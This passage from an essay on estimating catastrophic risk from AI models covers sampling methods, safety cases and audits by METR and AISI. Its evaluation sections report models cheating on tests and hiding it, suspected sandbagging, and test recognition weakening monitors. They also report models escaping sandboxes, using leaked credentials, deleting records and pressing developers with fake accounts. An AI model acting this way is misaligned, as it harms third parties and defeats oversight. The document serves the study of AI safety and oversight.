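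Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used this method on five models trained to be safe. They weakened each model's tendency to refuse by adjusting its activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes a request. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. 500 samples were enough to measure failure rates of around 1 in 10,000.

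They also showed that a single test can be misleading. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording a request can also change the result. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia about 1 time in a million, but to a paraphrase 19% of the time. A very low failure rate for one wording therefore doesn't mean the rate will be low for another. The method also relies on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful, and that model can be wrong.

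Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrained a model's weights to make a chosen event more likely. They tried more than 300 events whose true probability they could check independently, such as certain words or word fragments appearing in the output. Some of the events were as rare as one in a billion, and the models had up to 2.6 billion weights. In the group of events that was easiest to check, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for probabilities below 1 in 10 million.

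The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from the smaller model, 95% of estimates for these very rare events typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That is impressive for events that ordinary testing would never find. But in the invented case, the developer's estimate is only ten times below the legal limit, so an error of that size could make an illegal model look legal. The altered model may also fail in only one way when the original can fail in several. The estimate will then usually be too low, because the sample contains none of the other failures.

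Both methods need access to the model's weights, so an outside reviewer could use them only with the developer's cooperation.

### Estimating risk from a model's internals

Importance sampling works only if the tester can make the failure happen. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophe without finding any input that causes one.

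The proposal starts with a probability distribution over inputs instead of a list of them. A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which computes new activations from the previous layer's. The analyst approximates the distribution of the first layer's activations, for instance by their averages and how they vary together, and uses this to approximate the distribution at the next layer, and so on. After the last layer, a "catastrophe detector" classifies the model's action, and the analyst estimates the probability that the detector raises an alarm. In ARC's example, the detector raises an alarm only if 20 features of an action are all extreme at once. If each is extreme 1 time in 100 and they are independent, the probability is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, which is far too small to measure by sampling.

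Assuming independence can be as badly wrong here as it is for two backup generators in the path of the same flood. ARC gives the example of a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no answer, computes it again in the next layer and checks whether the two match. They always match, but an analyst who models one layer at a time loses track of where the first answer came from, treats the two answers as separate coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match. ARC presents this layer-by-layer method as a simple illustration of the kind of method it wants, and considers it fundamentally flawed for this and other reasons.

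Nobody knows how to build the catastrophe detector either. ARC's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system examine the stronger one's actions. The estimate will leave out any catastrophic action that the stronger system can find but the weaker one has no chance of recognising. It will also miss any danger that arises only from inputs the model expects to meet in the world but testers cannot produce. ARC hopes that rough estimates will be enough to distinguish a model that would deliberately cause a catastrophe from one that would not, because the first should cause catastrophes far more often. A law with a numerical limit would need more precise estimates.

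The experiments so far are on a much smaller scale. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), a study from ARC, tested estimation methods on language models with one, two and four layers. The stand-in for a disaster was a model predicting one particular word or fragment after random text. Wu and Hilton ran each model on more than 4 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

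The best method that used activations split each activation into two parts and treated the parts as independent. It combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,000 real samples into about 4 billion synthetic ones. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested these methods and found a problem with that comparison. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest events and gave an estimate of zero. The method that recombined activations never gave an estimate of zero, but it overestimated, most of all for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which breaks a rare event into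 a series of less rare steps, was usually more accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the older activation method did better because it tended to overestimate. A regulator might reasonably prefer it too, since any model with an estimated risk of zero would be legal.

A newer ARC method beats sampling by a wide margin, but only on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tracked the distribution of activations in more detail through small networks with random weights. With the same amount of computing, ordinary sampling could have tried about 5,700 inputs, too few to measure events much rarer than 1 in 5,700. The new method's error stayed below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that. However, training gives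 a deployed model's weights a structure that random weights lack, and the method's guarantees do not cover that structure.

### Extrapolating from the worst results

Researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators have tried a more practical approach, which predicts the worst result in a large sample from the worst results in a small one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability p that each test request produces a harmful reply. They convert it into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

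log(share of requests that score above ψ) = aψ + b

The worst of n requests should be roughly a 1 in n case, so the share is set to 1/n. This gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which is then converted back into a probability.

In an invented example, the worst of 100 requests has a 1 in 100 million chance (10^−8) of producing a harmful reply, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance (10^−4). The exponent halves when the number of requests grows tenfold, so the formula predicts a 1 in 100 chance (10^−2) for the worst of 10,000 requests and a 1 in 10 chance (10^−1) for the worst of 100,000. Safeguards that looked excellent in a test of 1,000 requests would be close to failing in a modest public release.

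Jones and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's Claude models with requests for help in making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all sample sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out other ways of giving the same help. Angell and colleagues used their better estimates of harmful replies in a similar forecast, and it accurately predicted the worst cases among several thousand paraphrased requests that they had set aside.

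The largest extrapolation that Jones and colleagues checked was about a thousandfold, while popular AI services handle billions of requests a day. They also assumed that future requests would be of the same kind as the test requests, which is least likely to be true of determined attackers. Each forecast depends on only ten results, so a different sample could give quite a different forecast.

These techniques could help estimate how often the safeguards fail, which is the disputed step in the invented case. But they measure only how often a model produces a certain output, so the number of attackers and the chance that an attack succeeds would still be guesses.

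### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose the developer combines all its evidence into a careful argument that the risk of disaster is 1 in 100,000. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that such a figure is the probability of disaster assuming the argument is sound. The underlying theory might be wrong, the model might leave something out, or the arithmetic might contain a mistake. If any of these errors is much more likely than 1 in 100,000, the figure is not a reliable estimate of the risk.

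The full probability is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the argument puts the risk at 1 in 100,000 but has a 1% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The total risk is then 0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1.1 in 10,000, which is over the legal limit of 1 in 10,000. More than 90% of that comes from the possibility of a flaw. Even if the developer improved its safeguards until the argument gave a risk of one in a billion, the total would still be slightly over the limit. If the estimate stayed at 1 in 100,000, the developer would have to reduce the chance of a flaw to about 0.9% to meet the limit.

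It seems fair to assume that 1% of arguments about a new technology are flawed. The developer's calculation, for example, wrongly treated an attacker's whole campaign as a single request. The possibility of a flaw matters more when the estimated risk is smaller. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who put the chance of a disaster at a particle collider below 10^−40. The physicist may well be right that the collider is safe, but the chance of a mistake in the reasoning must be vastly higher than 10^−40.

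One objection is that this reasoning could condemn almost anything. No argument is certain, so a critic can always imagine a flaw, attach a large enough risk to it and get a total above the limit. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar objection to its own principle that a big enough potential disaster lowers the bar for taking a warning seriously. Philosophers call this kind of problem "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger gets money out of someone by describing enormous stakes that are almost certainly imaginary. The paper replies that the objection is irrelevant to AI because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply is a fair defence of worrying about AI in general, but those probabilities mostly concern the whole technology, so they don't justify the 1 in 100 for a particular model.

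A better reply is that the correction matters only when the risk would be high if the argument failed. A toaster manufacturer's safety argument may also have a 1% chance of being flawed. But people have used toasters for over a century, and no toaster has killed 1,000 people, so the risk of such a disaster is negligible even if the argument is wrong. Allowing for the possible flaw therefore adds almost nothing to the estimated risk. For an AI model, the closest equivalent is the record of earlier models. If comparable models had been in use for a total of 300 years (another invented figure) without a mass-casualty event, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1 in 100 per year. The true risk could be far lower, but the record of earlier models is only partial evidence about a more capable one.

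The correction also leaves high estimates almost unchanged. If the reviewer's argument for 1 in 1,000 has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk is zero if it is, the total falls only to 0.99 in 1,000. The developer therefore has more to gain than the reviewer from making its argument reliable. One way is to find a second argument for the same conclusion. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. As long as either argument alone supports the estimate of 1 in 100,000, the total falls to about 1.1 in 100,000, well within the limit. But if both arguments depend on the assumption that only 10 groups a year will attempt an attack, an error in that number could invalidate both.

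## How far evaluations of AI models can be trusted

Much of the evidence in a developer's argument comes from evaluations. No test score directly gives any of the three numbers the developer and the reviewer multiply in the invented case. But testers who attack the safeguards can help estimate how often those safeguards fail. Tests of dangerous abilities and trials with novices can help estimate how often an attack would succeed. Tests of the model's own behaviour concern a danger that the calculation leaves out, an AI system that acts against its operators.

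### From a test score to a number of deaths

A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model can do something that would help cause a disaster, usually with its safeguards switched off. For example, Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, could find 1,829 software flaws that had already been published. The model found 89.6% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A low score on such a test suggests that the model could not help an attacker much, if the test covers the steps attackers find hardest and the testers got the model to perform as well as it can. A high score shows that the model can remove one obstacle to an attack. Whether people then die depends on the other obstacles, such as how hard it is to get from a hacked office computer to the controls of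 a water supply.

A developer may deploy a model even when evaluations show that it has dangerous abilities. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 even though the model met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card (the safety document that a developer publishes with a model), in which OpenAI wrote that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. The public's safety then depends on those safeguards, because the company can no longer argue that the model lacks dangerous cyber abilities.

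Trials with people, such as Active Site's with beginners in a biology laboratory, come closer to measuring what an attacker would gain. If the model makes no difference to the results, beginners probably can't use it to make a weapon, as long as the volunteers' harmless task is about as hard as the real one and real attackers are no more skilled or patient than the volunteers. If it makes a large difference, more people could complete the stage of making a weapon that the trial imitates, but they would still have to complete the other stages.

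*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a different exercise, in which Anthropic had experts work with Mythos 5.2. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model, and graders thought the work would have taken 15 working days without it. Yet no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A regulator could conclude that the model saves experts a great deal of time, or that it helps them write plans that probably wouldn't work. The estimates of time saved are also opinions, whereas a randomised trial compares people who had the model with people who did not.

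Attacking a model's safeguards is the most direct test of what the developer and the reviewer dispute. A successful attack proves that the safeguards can be bypassed, but a failed one shows only that these testers found no way through in the time they had. To treat that failure as evidence of safety, the developer has to assume that nobody will try harder after release. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak" (a general way around a model's safety rules) in one generation of models and several hours in a later one. This is progress, but several hours is still a short time for a group planning a mass murder.

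The result also applies only to the safeguards that the testers faced. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A test that finds Fable safe is therefore no evidence that Mythos is safe, because the safety of Mythos depends more on Anthropic choosing the right customers.

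Behavioural tests give a model a chance to do something its developer would not want and record how often it does. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would try to sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.2 more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from everything outside it. The model could complete most of the tasks only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

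A bad result in such a test is direct evidence that a model will sometimes exceed its limits, but a good result is evidence about real use only if the model behaves the same way when the opportunity is real. Neither result is enough to estimate how many people a model might kill, because a model can exceed its limits, for example by reading a forbidden file, without causing any deaths.

The percentages also depend heavily on the test. In a similar Anthropic test called Siren, Mythos 5 misused outside resources in 25.8% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series did so in 0.6% to 1.6%, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026). Mythos 5 did far worse than Mythos 5.2 in both tests, so a regulator can be fairly confident about which model behaves better. But a risk calculation requires knowing how often models do this in everyday use, which,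 as Exame points out, the Siren rates do not estimate.

### Why a clean result can mislead

A low score may reflect a poor test rather than a weak model. Getting a model's best performance, which testers call elicitation, takes time, computing power and skill, and a determined attacker may put in more of all three than the testers did. In one set of cybersecurity tests, AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes, though it has used up to 100 million in other experiments. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the lower limit makes models easier to compare but understates what they can do.

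Tests also become less informative once models succeed at nearly every task, because the score can't distinguish a model that is slightly too good for the test from one that is far too good. In May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a newer version completed both of AISI's simulated company networks, including one that no model had completed before. AISI estimated that models' ability at cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, their ability would grow almost sixfold in a year, so a test that is hard when legislators write it into a law may be easy by the time the law takes effect.

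Once a model reaches the top score on a test, its developer can no longer simply argue that the model can't do the dangerous thing, and has to rely more on judgement. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but complains that it was unclear what score would have shown otherwise. Unless somebody sets that score in advance, a developer can describe every new model as only a little more capable than the last.

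A model can also become more capable after the test. Users connect it to search engines, laboratory software or other models, and anyone who has its weights can train it further. The British trade association techUK, summarising an AISI report, notes that models with tools such as search are increasingly useful for parts of biological design. A test of the model alone at release therefore shows, at best, the minimum that people will be able to do with it a year later.

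High scores can mislead too. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI put five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five cheated. Some looked up answers online or worked around network restrictions. A model that cheats looks more capable than it is, which could make a legal model look illegal. Asking the model afterwards helps little, because models admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time. A reviewer therefore has to examine what the model did as well as its score.

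The opposite error, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, is more dangerous. Researchers call this sandbagging. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than its predecessor on some biology tests, and Mowshowitz worries that sandbagging might be part of the reason. A small drop could equally be chance or a side effect of training, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

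### Models that recognise a test

Sandbagging is easier for a model that can tell when somebody is testing it. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested, and acknowledged that this makes the two models' real-world behaviour harder to predict. OpenAI likewise found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did.

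The highest figure comes from UK AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026). In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. AISI was studying whether monitors can catch AI systems that misbehave. A monitor is often another AI model, which reads a system's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

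The 96% figure includes every case in which the model considered that it might be in a test, even if it was unsure or behaved no differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a narrower measure that Anthropic used. In an automated audit, an investigator examined the model's internal activity during each conversation. A judge then scored, from 1 to 10, how far the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of conversations scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

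cheema objects that Anthropic reported little or nothing about how these choices changed. The direction matters a great deal. If a model becomes more careful when it suspects a test, its results will look better than its behaviour in real use. If it becomes more reckless because it thinks nothing is real, they will look worse.

Researchers can suppress the internal activity that accompanies test recognition to see whether that recognition makes a model look better or worse than it is. When Anthropic did this to Mythos Preview, the model cooperated with misuse somewhat more often and became slightly more deceptive, according to the blogger akulakov. Ordinary tests had apparently made the model look a little better than it was. But researchers can suppress only the forms of recognition they know how to find.

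According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by Ivanov, the outside testing organisation Apollo Research examined early versions of the model in January 2026. Apollo found no egregious misalignment (behaviour contrary to the developer's intentions), but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, suggests that testers could in theory measure how well a model can evade detection, and use the answer to decide how far to trust a test that finds nothing wrong.

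Suppose, pessimistically, that a clean result is worthless as evidence whenever the model considers that it might be in a test, and that this happens 96% of the time. Only 40 of 1,000 clean tests would then count, and by the rule of three, the upper bound on how often the model misbehaves would rise from 0.3% to 7.5%. This bound assumes that the 40 tests were otherwise like the rest. If the model failed to suspect a test mainly when it had nothing to gain by misbehaving, those 40 would be even weaker evidence.

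### When testing causes the harm

After OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. It eventually found four, which *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines. In each one, a Claude model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target as a cybersecurity exercise. The model was told it had no internet access, but an error in the test's configuration had given it access.

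Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a real security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading users' data in bulk and deleting records. An unreleased research model broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations and stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

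Anthropic first described the incidents it had found as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written that they were in a simulation. It later decided that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

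AISI also had an incident in July 2026, but it had deliberately given the models internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker would have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the developer refused and that AISI found no resulting harm.

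Newer models seem to behave better, but nobody is sure why. Anthropic simulated an earlier test of its own in which Mythos 5 had published the malicious package. In the simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

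A model's claim that it thought everything was simulated is a weak excuse for bad behaviour. In simulated versions of AISI's test, Mythos 5 often attacked people even though it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

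### Can a test be both safe and conclusive?

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, an article in *Science*, that no test of a sufficiently capable AI agent can be both safe and reliable. They were concerned with agents that plan over long periods to achieve a goal, and that might achieve it more fully by taking control away from people. To find out whether such an agent would use an opportunity to escape human control, testers have to give it one. A real opportunity may lead to the disaster the test is meant to prevent, but the agent may recognise a fake one and behave well until a real one arrives. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not let anyone build agents this capable.

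The incidents of 2026 support this argument in one respect. The most revealing evidence about Mythos 5 came from tests that exposed real people to it, while safer audits had missed the problem. UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after its incident. Its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most testing about two months later, with tighter limits on internet access and monitoring in real time. These changes made the tests safer but less like the conditions in which Mythos 5 misbehaved.

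However, the argument applies only to an agent that can recognise a fake opportunity and do catastrophic damage with a real one. Current models can apparently recognise fake opportunities at least some of the time, but the harm in 2026 was limited to stolen credentials, stolen or deleted data and alarmed developers. As long as a test can do no worse than that, testers can still learn a lot while risking only tolerable harm. It is hard to know when a model has become too dangerous for such tests, because a test of its ability to do catastrophic damage could miss the change.

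A test that catches some dangerous models is useful to a regulator enforcing a deployment ban, even if it can't prove that the others are safe. If a model attacks real developers, the test has shown that it will do so, even if passing would not have shown that the model was safe.

Researchers can also look for evidence in a model's internal activity, without giving it an opportunity to cause harm. This avoids the choice between a dangerous test and a fake one, but the methods are immature. In the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals only "weakly suggested" that its statements might not match its internal state.

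Testers can instead check whether a model could do serious damage if it tried, whatever its goals. They instruct it to misbehave and count how often the monitors catch it. Anthropic tested its monitors on records of the incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but another kind, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed Mythos 5's malicious package because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

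### Joining the evidence in a safety case

No single test can show that a model is legal, so a developer has to combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains how to write one for advanced AI. The developer defines the system and how people will use it, lists the outcomes it must not cause, and argues that the chance of those outcomes is acceptably low.

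Developers can make four kinds of argument that an AI model will not cause a catastrophe. An inability argument is that the model could not cause one even if it tried. A control argument is that the model might be able to, but safeguards would stop it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model would behave well even if nothing stopped it. A deference argument relies on the judgement of another AI system that people already have reason to trust. Inability arguments are the easiest to check, because capability tests provide direct evidence for or against them, but they stop working as models improve. Developers then need arguments that depend more on how the model behaves, and these are weakened most when a model can recognise that it is being tested.

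Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a recent example of such an argument. It makes eight claims to show that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Another is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It bases the "very unlikely" claim on its experience of earlier models, deliberate attempts to train misaligned ones, a review of its training methods and its assessment of the models themselves. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

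A reviewer with enough access could check much of this by rerunning the tests, reading the transcripts, confirming that the tested model is the one in use, and planting examples of misbehaviour to see whether the monitors catch them. They could also check that the conclusion follows from the claims. But one of the eight claims is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways a catastrophe could happen, and no test can establish that. The reviewer also has to judge whether the test scenarios resemble real use, and whether the four kinds of support for the "very unlikely" claim are independent. For example, if all the models recognised their tests, experience with earlier models and the assessment of new ones could both be wrong for that reason.

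Claims in words are also hard to compare with a numerical limit. Suppose that "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means a 60% chance, and that an undetected misaligned model would cause a catastrophe within a year if nothing stopped it. "Very unlikely" would then have to mean a chance of at most 1 in 4,000 to satisfy the invented law. If it meant 1 in 20, as it could well in ordinary speech, the risk would be 2%, or 200 times the limit. A court applying the invented law would need a precise number, though Anthropic may have good reasons for not giving numbers it can't support.

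In April 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". After the incidents, it raised its rating for catastrophic misalignment to "low", citing increased uncertainty in its system card for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was right to change the rating, but an outsider cannot tell whether the change from "very low" to "low" means the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

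Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators set a maximum acceptable probability and consider a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. In the invented example, the reviewer's estimate of 1 in 1,000 would be the conclusion of the risk case. The reviewer might accept all of the developer's test results and still argue that the attackers in those tests gave up too soon.

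## Who makes the estimate and who audits it

The developer and the reviewer in the invented case have so far argued as equals. A law with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would have to specify whose estimate counts, and there are five plausible candidates.

| Estimator | Access | Skill | Independence | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | Knows its own model best | None | Too low |
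| Government institute | Whatever the law or the company allows | High in a few countries | From the company, but not from politics | Either |
| Licensed private evaluator | Set by law or contract | High, but few people have it | Depends on who chooses and pays | Too low if the developer is the client |
| Expert panel | Usually documents only | Broad, with little hands-on testing | Good, if members have no ties to the industry | Depends on who is on the panel |
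| Insurer | Whatever it demands before selling cover | Strong on statistics, weaker on AI | Good, since its own money is at stake | Too high for modest losses, too low for enormous ones |

A developer has an incentive to estimate low, since a high estimate would stop it from selling its product. Government officials have an incentive to estimate high, because they can expect public disgrace if they approve a model that later kills people, while hardly anyone will hear about it if they block a harmless one. But a government that sees AI as a race against a rival country may push official estimates back down. An expert panel has less to gain either way. However, superforecasters and AI specialists gave estimates of extinction by 2030 that differed by a factor of 200, so whoever picks the panel's members may also determine its estimate.

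An insurer would reveal its estimate through its price. If a policy paid out $10 billion for a disaster that killed 1,000 people, the expected payout at the legal limit would be $1 million a year. An insurer that offered the policy for $300,000 a year would be betting its own money that the model was legal. But insurers charge extra when they have no past losses to study, so a high price might reflect ignorance more than danger. An insurer also cannot lose more than it owns. If it has $1 billion, it loses the same amount in a $10 billion disaster as in a $10 trillion one, so it has no reason to charge for the difference, and its price would reflect the worst disasters least.

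None of the outsiders could produce a good estimate without the developer's evidence, so the practical arrangement is for the developer to make the first estimate and someone else to check it. This is roughly what happens now, except that the check is mostly voluntary.

### The developer's own report

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its set of voluntary rules for handling dangerous models. Version 3, from February 2026, introduced a risk report every three to six months. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, each report is meant to cover the threats the company has considered, its evidence and its safeguards. It should also be candid about risks that Anthropic's models pose even when competitors' models pose them too. The company promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking outside review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of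 Anthropic's board, could have asked for an outside review of the August 2026 report, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that it had not.

The reports give their conclusions in words rather than numbers. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic misalignment from Mythos 5.2 as "low", partly because the model behaved better in tests. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed, but complained that such ratings are "a function of vibes". He says Anthropic collects a lot of data, finds the new model moderately more capable than the last one, and decides whether that crosses a threshold. Anthropic also sets the thresholds, and in August it revised the ones for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons.

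Stating probabilities in words makes both the conclusion and the reasoning behind it hard to audit. Of the four lines of evidence behind Anthropic's claim that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely", two support only "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". The claim may well follow, since several independent pieces of weak evidence can add up to strong evidence, but an auditor can't check that step the way they could check a calculation with numerical probabilities. The August report also includes a review of the misalignment assessment written by Claude, which is an odd choice of reviewer because the assessment is about whether Claude can be trusted.

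The great advantage of self-reporting is that the developer knows where to look. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in the same report. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models' replies. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

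A tester who attacked the public product for those 11 months could not have found this gap. The gap matters for the invented case because the developer's calculation assumes that an attacker has to get past the safeguards. Safeguards with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 don't protect against someone who can get in without facing them. Outsiders learned of the lapse only because Anthropic chose to publish it, for which the company deserves credit.

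### What outside reviewers saw

The nonprofit METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, with very different access each time. The first report, a trial run in October 2025, was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which put the risk that a model's own actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR read drafts of it with and without redactions, studied internal documents, sent written questions and interviewed staff (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). A few months later, Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. This time METR saw the unredacted text and a draft of the company's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

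In May 2026, METR made its sharpest criticism, of Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) found that the survey was small, that its questions were too coarse, and that earlier research had shown that people answer such questions badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In its argument, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

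METR found that the evidence in the report did not support the conclusion. It still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and the model's record since release suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do such research. An auditor can therefore find that an estimate is right but that the developer has not justified it. A law that requires an audit has to specify whether the auditor should judge the estimate or the developer's justification, because in May the model would have been allowed under the first standard and blocked under the second.

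For the October 2026 review of Anthropic's August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied on much less, working only from the report's internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers changed some wording at Anthropic's request but none of their conclusions. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz sums up METR's verdict as questioning the method while affirming that the risk was low.

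Anthropic gave METR far more access for another section of the August report. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, studying internal data and interviewing employees about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set for this danger.

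That is the closest real parallel to the invented case, in which an outsider with good access thinks a model may be over the line and the developer thinks it is not. The dispute has continued. Days after METR estimated that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times, the company decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its threshold. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could not be confident of this after reading METR's findings. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, but he considers the two models reasonably close in ability.

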